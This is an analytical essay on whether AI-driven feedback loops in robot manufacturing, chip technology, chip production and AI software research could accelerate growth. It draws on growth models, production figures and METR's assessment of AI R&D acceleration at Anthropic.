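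Full closure is possible in principle. Friedman pointed out that all the factories in the United States, taken together, can make more factories, though people run them. The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient system of machines could be. Today, a system that makes its own advanced chips would probably have to include nearly the whole chip industry, because no single country makes all the necessary tools and materials.

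### The missing 5 percent

Suppose a robot factory makes 95 percent of its own equipment by weight and buys the other 5 percent. It starts with 100 tons of equipment and could double every year if it always had enough bought parts. The first doubling needs 5 tons of them, the second 10 and the third 20. The table shows what happens if the supplier can deliver as much as the factory wants, at most 20 tons a year, or 20 tons in the first year and 20 percent more each year after that:

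| Year | Unlimited parts | At most 20 tons a year | Limit grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 tons | 100 tons | 100 tons |
| 3 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,491 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 | 3,316 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 | 9,727 |

The limit makes no difference for the first three years. After that, the factory adds 400 tons a year if the supply is fixed. If the supply grows by 20 percent a year, the factory's growth rate falls towards 20 percent. Raising closure from 95 to 99 percent would let the factory add five times as much from the same supply, but in the long run it would still grow only as fast as the supply.

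For robots, chips are part of that 5 percent. Mint (2026) describes a humanoid design from Nvidia that combines a body from the Chinese company Unitree, hands from the start-up Sharpa and Nvidia's own Jetson Thor computer. A robot's chips weigh very little, so a factory could make 99.9 percent of a robot by weight and still depend completely on someone else's fab. Terafab's plan to make chips for Optimus would bring their production in-house.

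Advanced chips in turn depend on ASML's lithography machines. If the number of these machines stopped growing, annual chip output would stop growing too, and the robot population could grow by only a fixed number each year. If ASML delivered the same number of new machines every year, chip output would rise and the number of robots would grow faster, but still not exponentially. If ASML increased its deliveries by 30 percent every year, the increase it plans for 2027, the number of robots could eventually double about every 2.6 years. All three cases assume that each lithography machine keeps making the same number of chips and each robot keeps using the same number. To escape this limit, robots would have to build the lithography machines too, including their optics and the chips inside them.

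Robot makers are currently short of simpler things than chips, which would limit the number of robots only at a much larger scale than today's. If each robot needs one large processor and a wafer holds 60, a million robots need about 17,000 wafers, which Rapidus's planned fab would make in about three weeks. A billion robots a year would need 1.4 million wafers a month for processors alone, more than Terafab's long-term target for logic and memory together. Robot makers would also have to compete for chips with data centre operators, who can probably pay more for now.

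### Robots made in 2026

Tesla has announced the largest production capacity. It designed its first Optimus line, in Fremont, California, to build a million robots a year, and it is building a second factory in Texas with a long-term goal of 10 million a year (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Musk wants Tesla to build 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week*).

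Tesla has not published how many Optimus robots it makes. *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (Infobae, 2026) notes that in October the company listed Fremont as being in its initial ramp-up, without giving a number of robots or a price. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September that Tesla was making several hundred a week, that the robots' hands broke and that suppliers could not keep up. At 500 a week, Tesla would make 26,000 a year, less than 3 percent of the line's designed capacity.

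Tesla's difficulties illustrate incomplete closure. An Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said that the slowest part of the supply chain sets the output, according to 易. The hands are the hardest part of the hardware because they need custom gears and have to last. Musk has also said that nearly all the components are new and have no supply chain yet, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Other companies are starting to build one. LG plans to sell robot joints abroad from 2027 and has agreed with three other Korean robot makers on a common way to describe them, Observer reports.

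Most humanoids on the market come from China. The research firms Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global published fairly similar counts for the first half of 2026, which appear in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* and WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), respectively. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a much higher figure from the head of a Chinese industry body. Таралеж cites a Bank of America forecast.

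| Source of figure | First half of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | over 50,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | about 60,000 |
| Chinese industry body | over 40,000, from China alone | — |
| Bank of America | — | about 90,000 |

The gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid or a shipment. The highest forecast is less than a tenth of the capacity Tesla has announced for Fremont alone.

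Shipments were 3.7 times as high as in the first half of 2025, according to Smart Analytics Global. This growth is much faster than the one-year doubling in Forethought's estimate, but people and conventional machines presumably did nearly all the work. A small industry can grow this fast for a few years by hiring workers and ordering parts from existing suppliers, as makers of smartphones and electric cars once did.

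Ordinary industrial robots, such as the arms that weld cars, are far more numerous, but their number is growing much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number in use rose by 9 percent in 2025, to 5 million, and that factories installed more than 600,000. At that rate, the total doubles in about eight years. The federation expects annual installations to grow by about 7 percent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*. Trammell and Korinek mention that one of them, in unfinished work on the supply chains for robots and computers, had found little sign of self-reinforcing growth by September 2025.

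Few humanoids do much useful work yet. According to Таралеж, about 7,000 went to industrial and professional users in 2025, some only to collect training data, and carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten. Foxconn has only slightly more at its Texas sites. In a trial at LG's washing-machine factory in Tennessee, a wheeled robot carried the tops of washers and loaded drain pumps, Observer reports. Smart Analytics Global counts more than 70 percent of this year's shipments as industrial or commercial, but An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* adds that the number doing economically valuable work is still fairly small.

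Tesla's first production robots will not make other robots either. They will go to a training programme called Optimus Academy, where Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks, according to 易. Making that many at 500 a week would take roughly five to nine months. Deliveries to other companies should start around the end of 2027.

Trade restrictions could also slow progress. In late July, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and their components, An ninh Thủ đô reports. Chinese companies make about 97 percent of the world's humanoids, so American factories covered by the ban must rely on a much smaller supply.

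### Designing a factory and building it

A common objection to this scenario is that designing an automated factory is far easier than building one. Even if today's computers can run software clever enough to design a fully automated chip factory, someone still has to make its tools, pour its foundations and connect its pipes. To reproduce itself, the factory also has to make much more than chips, and it needs robots with much better arms and hands than any now on sale. An AI system, however intelligent, may not know that the ground at the site is softer than the survey indicated, or that a supplier's valves tend to leak. The resulting mistakes take weeks to fix, and the AI has to learn about many of them by making them.

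Forethought argues that AI can get started without robots by directing people. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could watch the whole site, tell each person what to do next and change the plan when something went wrong. Forethought estimates that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. Output would double again as AI took over office jobs and people moved into manual work. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold.

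This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can happen until robots are ready, but the tenfold figure is probably too high for chip production. Forethought gets its factor of three for organisations by comparing the best firms with the average, but a few of the best firms already make nearly all advanced chips. American builders have more to gain because few of their workers have built a fab before. AI could make up for some of that inexperience by guiding workers through headsets, but this guidance would not speed up permits or deliveries from ASML.

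Directing people also raises output only once. After a tenfold increase, or a little over three doublings, there are no more office workers to retrain and little left to gain from better instructions. Until then, people can do the jobs and make the parts that robots cannot, so robots could help expand production long before they reach full closure. For output to keep doubling after the tenfold increase, robots would have to take over the remaining work, including making their own hands.

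## The conditions under which the loop accelerates

A robot population that doubles every year has a constant growth rate. The loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the last. That could happen if AI also does the research that improves chips and software, since better AI would then mean more and better researchers. But research gets harder as a field advances, so the extra researchers may achieve less and less.

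### One field on its own

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets out of a given chip. In a simple model of research by a fixed number of people, S improves at the speed

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

where β measures diminishing returns. The researchers use the software they have already made, so each improvement helps them make the next. If β is 0, doubling S doubles the speed of improvement, and S grows exponentially. If β is above 0, the speed falls behind. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β), which shrinks as S gets larger.

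Starting from S = 1, the equation gives S = (1 + βt)^(1/β) after t years, or ordinary exponential growth if β is 0:

| β | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.1 | 3,125 | infinite after 5 years |
| 0 | 2.7 | 55 | 22,026 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 19 | 243 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

With β = 0.2, better software helps make better software throughout the ten years, but the software's growth rate falls by two thirds over that time. Self-improvement leads to an explosion here only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier.

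The result changes if AI joins the research team, because better software then also means more researchers. Suppose AI does a share f of the research tasks and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling S then multiplies the total research input by 2^f, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = S^(1+f−β)

Growth now accelerates if f is greater than β. With β = 0.5, AI has to do more than half of the research. With β = 1, even full automation produces only steady exponential growth.

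Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this approach to a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord points out that S measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. The equation is therefore something of a lower bound, since AI could also research how to make itself smarter.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) expresses the same condition in terms of doublings. Fully automated progress accelerates if doubling the research input doubles the output more than once. The number of output doublings is 1/β. Human population growth accelerated in this way, taking about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people grew more food, and some of them also found better ways to farm. Growth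 has slowed because richer families have fewer children. A loop can therefore also weaken because people stop turning its output into new input.

### Two fields together

The amount of research AI can do depends on chips as well as software:

AI labour = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on chips

Progress in one field can therefore make up for diminishing returns in the other. Suppose β is 1.5 in both software and hardware, and AI does all the research. If AI labour grows by 12 percent a year, software improves by 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 percent a year. If hardware did not improve, AI labour would grow by only 8 percent, software growth would fall to about 5 percent, and both would keep slowing.

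But hardware also improves by 8 percent a year. The two growth rates add up, so AI labour grows by 16 percent, more than the 12 percent that produced the improvements. The next round starts from 16 percent, so growth speeds up, although neither field could have sustained this alone. In general, with full automation, growth accelerates if the sum of 1/β across all the fields is more than 1.

### The condition for a whole economy

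Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this rule to an economy in which AI does some of the research and some of the ordinary work. Better technology helps researchers in other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

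| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of the work in producing goods and services that AI does | varies |
| f_S | Share of software research that AI does | varies |
| f_H | Share of hardware research that AI does | varies |
| f_A | Share of research on all other technology that AI does | varies |
| β_S | Diminishing returns in software | 1 |
| β_H | Diminishing returns in hardware | 0.2 |
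| β_A | Diminishing returns in other technology | 3.1 |
| α | Capital's share of income | about 1/3 |

Suppose that AI does 20 percent of the work everywhere and that AI labour grows by 10 percent a year. The research input in each field then grows by 2 percent a year. Hardware improves by 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 percent a year, software by 2 ÷ 1 = 2 percent, and other technology by 2 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.65 percent. The improvement in other technology makes the economy richer, so it builds more machines, and output rises by 0.65 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or about 1 percent, in total. AI's work in production adds another 2 percent to output, including the effect of the extra machines.

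If spending on chips keeps pace with output, AI labour can now grow by 10 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 15 percent a year. That is more than the original 10 percent, so growth accelerates. Hardware alone would have kept AI labour growing at 10 percent.

The threshold depends on where AI does the work. With automation at the same level everywhere, the left side of the condition is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48), so f has to be more than 1 ÷ 7.48, or 13 percent. The table shows how this and the other thresholds change if hardware research has stronger diminishing returns:

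| Where AI does the work | β_H = 0.2 | β_H = 0.33 | β_H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% | 18% | 29% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 33% | never |

The low thresholds result mostly from the low value of β_H. If β_H were 1, automating all of hardware research would bring the total to exactly 1, which means steady growth without acceleration. The same is true of software research at β_S = 1. By contrast, raising β_S to 2.5 while β_H stayed at 0.2 would raise the threshold for software and hardware together only from 17 to 19 percent.

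Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector, their model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The condition explains why so little extra automation is enough. Software research brings the total to 1, and the other sectors add 0.05 × 6.48 = 0.32, of which hardware research contributes 0.25.

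### Where factory robots come in

f_H counts only research on hardware. Work in a fab or on a server line is part of producing goods, so it counts towards f_Y, and each percentage point of f_Y adds a fifth as much to the total as a percentage point of f_H. An AI agent that designs circuits, or an AI system that chooses experiments for a new manufacturing process, contributes to the 20 percent threshold for hardware research. A robot that carries wafers does not.

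If machines did all the work of producing goods but none of the research, f_Y would be 1 and the total would be exactly 1. The economy would double at a steady rate, as self-copying robots would. Any automated research would then push it over the threshold, however strong the diminishing returns.

The condition probably understates what a specialised robot industry could do. It treats output as a single product, so, unlike in Trammell and Korinek's analysis, chip factories can't multiply while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Robots that made chips, fabs and more robots without outside parts would form a complete loop, however small their share of the economy. But partial automation of fabs, which is all chipmakers currently expect, contributes little in this model.

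### How reliable is the figure for hardware?

The value of 0.2 for β_H comes from the history of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase between 1971 and 2014 is about 6.7 percent a year. Over the same period, transistor density doubled about every two years, or 35 percent a year. Dividing 6.7 by 35 gives about 0.2.

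Density grew about three-million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold, a far higher return than in other fields, so the increase in effort is weak evidence against a hardware loop. The figure of 3.1 for technology in general comes from the same paper.

Other data suggest a similar value. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, starts from an estimate, based on GPU data from 2006 to 2022, that each doubling of hardware research led to about 5.2 doublings of computing power per dollar. This implies a β_H of 0.19.

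The historical return may still be a poor guide to what AI researchers would achieve, because research spending also paid for test wafers, laboratory tools and technicians. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing firms' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their 18-fold increase includes these physical inputs. Forethought assumes that thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research. If that is right, AI without robots or laboratories would have to do a third of the thinking, rather than a fifth, to cover 20 percent of all inputs. The middle column of the table of thresholds shows this case.

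Chipmakers also kept building more expensive fabs during those decades, and the new transistor designs would have been useless without them. The 20 percent threshold, for hardware research alone, is the least reliable of the three because it is based on this history of rising investment but assumes that economic output does not grow. The 13 percent threshold is somewhat more reliable because it assumes growing output, which helps pay for new fabs.

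Forethought starts with five doublings of output for each doubling of all inputs, and reduces this to three for a doubling of thinking alone. It then raises the figure to about six because better chips can also train a more capable model, which is worth more than having more researchers of the same ability. Finally, it lowers the figure to about four because the easier improvements will run out, and perhaps further because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. The step from three to six is the least certain. Without it, the estimate would be around two, which is still high enough for acceleration under full automation.

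Full automation of hardware research would fail to accelerate the loop on its own only if β_H were 1 or more, five times its historical value. If AI could take over only the thinking, it would fail at a β_H of 0.6 or more. Returns could fall that much near a physical limit, but that would be a sharp break with the past. The claim that 20 percent automation is enough holds only if past returns continue almost unchanged.

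### Tasks that hold up the rest

The condition also assumes that doing a lot more of one task can make up for doing too little of another. If AI does 20 percent of hardware research and AI labour rises a thousandfold, total research input in the model rises about fourfold (1,000^0.2). Further increases in AI labour would raise research input without limit.

In practice, tasks may be complements, meaning a project needs all of them in roughly fixed amounts. If people still do 80 percent of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI can make the project only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. Under this assumption, 20 percent automation could not start an explosion, whatever the value of β_H. A chip designer whose AI writes the logic instantly still has to wait for engineers to negotiate with the fab or work out why a sample overheats.

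Software research has a similar problem, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on training data and on computing power for experiments among the reasons software progress might slow. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that used to serve a thousand people would spend much of their time choosing which experiments to run.

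Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The argument is easiest to see in the extreme case where AI does its tasks instantly. The maximum speed-up is then 1 divided by the share of work left to people:

| Share of work left to people | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
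| 1% | 100 times |

If the human share halves every year, the limit on research speed doubles every year. People have the most to gain from automating whatever is holding up the work, so they put the most effort there. This is a strong argument against treating today's human tasks as a permanent limit. The forecast then depends on how fast automation spreads, rather than on whether it has reached 13 or 20 percent.

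The reply works less well for tasks that are slow for physical reasons, such as the 1,000-hour ageing test. If a robot loads the ovens, the task counts as automated, but the test still takes 1,000 hours. Much of the remaining time in hardware research is spent waiting on physical processes like this one.

### Forethought's odds for each loop

Forethought has estimated how likely each of the three loops is to accelerate after full automation, and by what factor each could raise AI's effective computing power before reaching physical limits. Effective computing power includes gains from better software, expressed as the equivalent in extra chips.

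| Loop | Main delay | Odds on its own | Odds combined with the loops above it | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | — | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 75% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 90% | 10⁵ |

These odds are rough judgements based on estimates of 1/β, the number of times output doubles when input doubles. They leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict. For software, where the input is research, Forethought uses a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It considers the value for chip technology to be comfortably above one. For chip production, the value starts at exactly one because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarcer raw materials could lower it, although innovation has made up for scarcity in the past.

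If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough by itself would be more than 96 percent. The combined odds are lower because the same discovery could weaken several loops. For example, if extra computing power turned out to add little intelligence, both chip loops would be weaker.

Forethought is more confident in chip production than Davidson and colleagues' condition, which gives factory work little weight, because the two analyses consider different degrees of automation. A fully automated chip industry would have a return of one before anyone improved the robots, so it would need very little help to accelerate. At half automation, chip production would be far from the threshold, while hardware research might already be past it. The analyses' agreement on the general rule is not independent confirmation. They share some mathematics, since the Forethought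 note draws on work by Halperin and Houlden, who co-wrote the 2026 paper.

The room for growth determines how long acceleration could last. Chip technology could improve a million-fold if chips approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Forethought expects only about a 100-fold improvement from the current kind of chip, or fewer than seven doublings. Beyond that, researchers would have to invent a new kind and find a way to manufacture it. Chip production could grow 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and by another factor of a billion if machines in space captured all the Sun's energy output.

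One scenario Forethought finds fairly plausible is a gradual explosion. The software and chip technology feedback loops are too weak to accelerate progress without the chip production loop, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as factories multiply, until AI's effective computing power doubles every few months or faster. In another scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the hardware loops take over later. Robotic factories matter in both scenarios, but in the second they arrive after AI has already changed a great deal.

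### What delay does to a loop

The equations so far assume that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. But an AI chip can help design its successors only after it has gone through the hardware cycle, which is probably a little over four years for Nvidia's Rubin. Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to go round once its generation time, and shows that this time largely determines whether growth can reach a singularity.

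If the loop's generation time is fixed, only a limited number of trips around it fit into any period. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the improvements are. Growth can be faster than exponential, but it can become infinite by a given date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth. The question is whether an equation that predicts it would describe a large part of the real rise.

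A thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how this might work with chips. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. After four years, they have made infinitely many doublings.

Now suppose that six months of the original two years go to making wafers and testing them, and that faster thinking does not shorten this part. The first doubling still takes two years, but the next takes 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 years, and no doubling can take less than six months:

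| Doublings completed | Years needed if everything speeds up | Years needed with six fixed months each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Computers still become about 1,000 times as fast in eight years, a far larger gain than in the past. But growth accelerates only at the start and then settles into steady doubling every six months. Ord considers it quite plausible that AI progress in general will follow this pattern, with growth at human speed, acceleration as machines take over, steady growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. The shortest loops, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions in seconds, improve only a small part of the system and probably run out of gains quickly. The longest loops, such as developing a successor to EUV lithography, take decades.

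Delay limits the speed of a loop but does not decide whether the loop amplifies improvements. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. The equivalent number for AI research is

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of research, χ is the fraction of that gain that gets through testing and into the next system, and σ is how fast progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. In chip design, χ would be low if AI agents proposed hundreds of good circuits but engineers had time to check only a few.

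The delay, τ, does not appear in R. But even with unlimited research capacity, Burtsev finds that an improvement cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ a year, which means it can at most be multiplied by R on each trip round the loop. With R = 1.5, the limits are as follows:

| Delay | Maximum growth rate | Time for an improvement to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 81% a year | 2.8 years |
| 31.5 months | 15% a year | 15 years |
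| 48 months | 10% a year | 23 years |

Burtsev assumes a six-month delay for AI research. The longer delays are the earlier estimates for today's hardware cycle and for one shortened by faster design, wafer processing and assembly. Automation that shortens the cycle therefore helps the loop even if it does not raise R. In this example, it raises the maximum growth rate by about half, but hardware remains much slower than software.

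This makes it hard to accept the six-year date for a singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. Software research alone brings their total to exactly 1, and most of the rest comes from hardware research. Six years is about one and a half of today's hardware cycles, so hardware improvements would have little time to build on each other. Some would arrive sooner, since AI could also improve chips already in development. Still, the simulation is probably right about the direction but too early in its timing.

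The chip industry as a whole might also have a high R that no single company could see in its own results. Burtsev shows that a group of organisations can amplify improvements together even if each one is below the threshold. For example, a chip designer and a manufacturer might each turn an improvement of 1 into a further 0.7 for themselves and 0.4 for the other. The improvements would fade if the companies worked separately, but together each company gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round, so the improvements grow. Trade secrets would reduce the 0.4, which is one argument for putting design and manufacturing under one owner, as Terafab intends.

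Amplification may not last, because σ rises as a technology approaches its limits and R eventually falls below 1. The improvements already made remain, and a new kind of chip or a new AI architecture could start another episode. In Burtsev's scenarios, feedback can also have a large effect without passing the threshold. The weakest version brings broadly human-level AI forward by less than three years, but far superhuman AI by about 22. These figures depend on parameters chosen for illustration, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ.

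### When software has to wait for chips

An accelerating software loop may still need more chips than factories can supply. Burtsev illustrates this with a scenario in which far superhuman AI takes 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and the supply of computing power doubles about every 2.8 years. Without a hardware limit, getting from human-level to far superhuman AI would take about 12 years. If the world has eight times the computing power needed for human-level AI when that level is reached, the supply stays ahead of the software. If it has only twice as much, the supply takes about 16 years to reach what far superhuman AI needs, and the last four are spent waiting for hardware. In that case, a robotic chip factory would speed up AI progress even if it contributed nothing to research.

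*GATE* treats the limit as a rising price instead. Anyone can add computing power faster, but suppliers then have to pay more for scarce machines, materials and skilled people. Let g be the computing power added in a year as a share of what already exists, and a the time the industry needs to expand comfortably. The average cost of the new chips, compared with the normal cost, is then

((1 + a × g)⁴ − 1) ÷ (4 × a × g)

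Epoch AI sets a at two years, based on VerWey's data on how long fabs take to build. The cost rises steeply with the speed of expansion:

| Computing power added in a year | Cost with a = 2 years | Cost with a = 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times normal | 1.2 times normal |
| 50% | 3.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 3.8 times |

The exponent of 4 is a judgement, and it looks too high for recent years. Foxconn expects its shipments of AI racks to more than double in 2026, and the industry is very unlikely to be paying ten times the normal cost to do it. But AI chips can still take over some of the factory capacity that used to serve other products, and expansion should get harder once that capacity runs out.

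*GATE* also assumes that hardware research slows as chips approach a maximum efficiency of 100,000 times today's. When chips are ten times as efficient as today's, a fifth of the way to that limit on a logarithmic scale, the growth rate is a fifth lower than it would be without the limit. The model leaves out AI's effect on technology in general, partly because including it would often produce explosive growth, which its method cannot easily handle. A *GATE* forecast without explosive growth is therefore weak evidence that such growth won't happen.

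Faster factory construction would have its largest effect on the costs in the last column of the cost table. If the industry could expand in half the time, doubling the world's computing power in a year would cost less than four times the normal price, rather than ten times. Construction robots alone could not achieve this, because the industry would also need EUV machines, memory and power stations in half the time.

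## What has been measured of the loop so far

Economists have made rough estimates of the strength of the software loop, but not yet of the chip technology or chip production loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much one improvement in AI helps to produce the next. It finds that the software loop is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is probably getting stronger. The lead author, Cunningham, works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Halperin and Trammell, who co-wrote two of the growth analyses described earlier, also worked on the paper, so it is not a fully independent check on those analyses.

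### How strong the software loop has to be

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. It follows an improvement round the loop: better AI makes research more productive, more research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

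return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research measures how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to the inputs to research. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, and it has roughly tripled every year. The number of researchers and the computing power they use for experiments have also roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1.

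They estimate the effect of algorithms on AI from the relationship between index scores and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Scores have risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute was multiplied by 2.72, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add the same amount.

That leaves the effect of AI on research, which has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index therefore has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A 15 percent gain makes the algorithms about 15 percent better, which adds 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1 point, so the first point leads to another.

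### Where the 9 percent comes from

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down, so the calculation assumes no gain at that point. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity rose by the same percentage with every point, the gain per point was

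4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.09

This is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. The engineers rated their own productivity, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would give about 4 percent per point. Research also needs a lot of computing power for experiments, so engineers' work is only part of it. If salaries make up a third of research costs, as one estimate for model training suggests, making people four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 1.6 (4^(1/3)), or 3 percent per point. The estimate also combines an engineers' survey that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview with the 16 points for Opus 4.8.

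The 15 percent threshold is no more certain. It depends on the return to research, and estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times. The lowest estimate for the largest models is 2.5 times. Research inputs may also have started growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The threshold moves as follows:

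| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Research inputs, growth per year | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 6 times | 25% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough to reach the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites returns to research of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI, which would put the threshold between 8 and 13 percent. So comparing 9 with 15 doesn't settle whether the loop has already passed the threshold or is still far below it.

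The average could also hide a rise in the gain per point. If engineers were 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16, the last eight points would have added 15 percent each, enough to reach the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but there are signs of an increase. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about the next step in a research project, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time.

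The effect could weaken again if AI speeds up only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Similarly, software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

### A look inside Anthropic

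METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since measured the speed of progress at one company directly. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

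METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's models have been gaining points on that index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI performance may improve fastest on those tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the causes.

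Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the polls were right and the two models were less than five points apart, the gain per point would exceed 15 percent. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Also, a company whose staff were all 12 times as productive but which progressed only twice as fast would have very large bottlenecks elsewhere.

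Progress can double in speed even if the loop is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. At 9 percent per point, each improvement leads to another about 0.56 times as large. The series 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … adds up to 2.3, so progress would eventually level off at 2.3 times its speed without AI's help. To show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, METR would have to find that the speed keeps rising.

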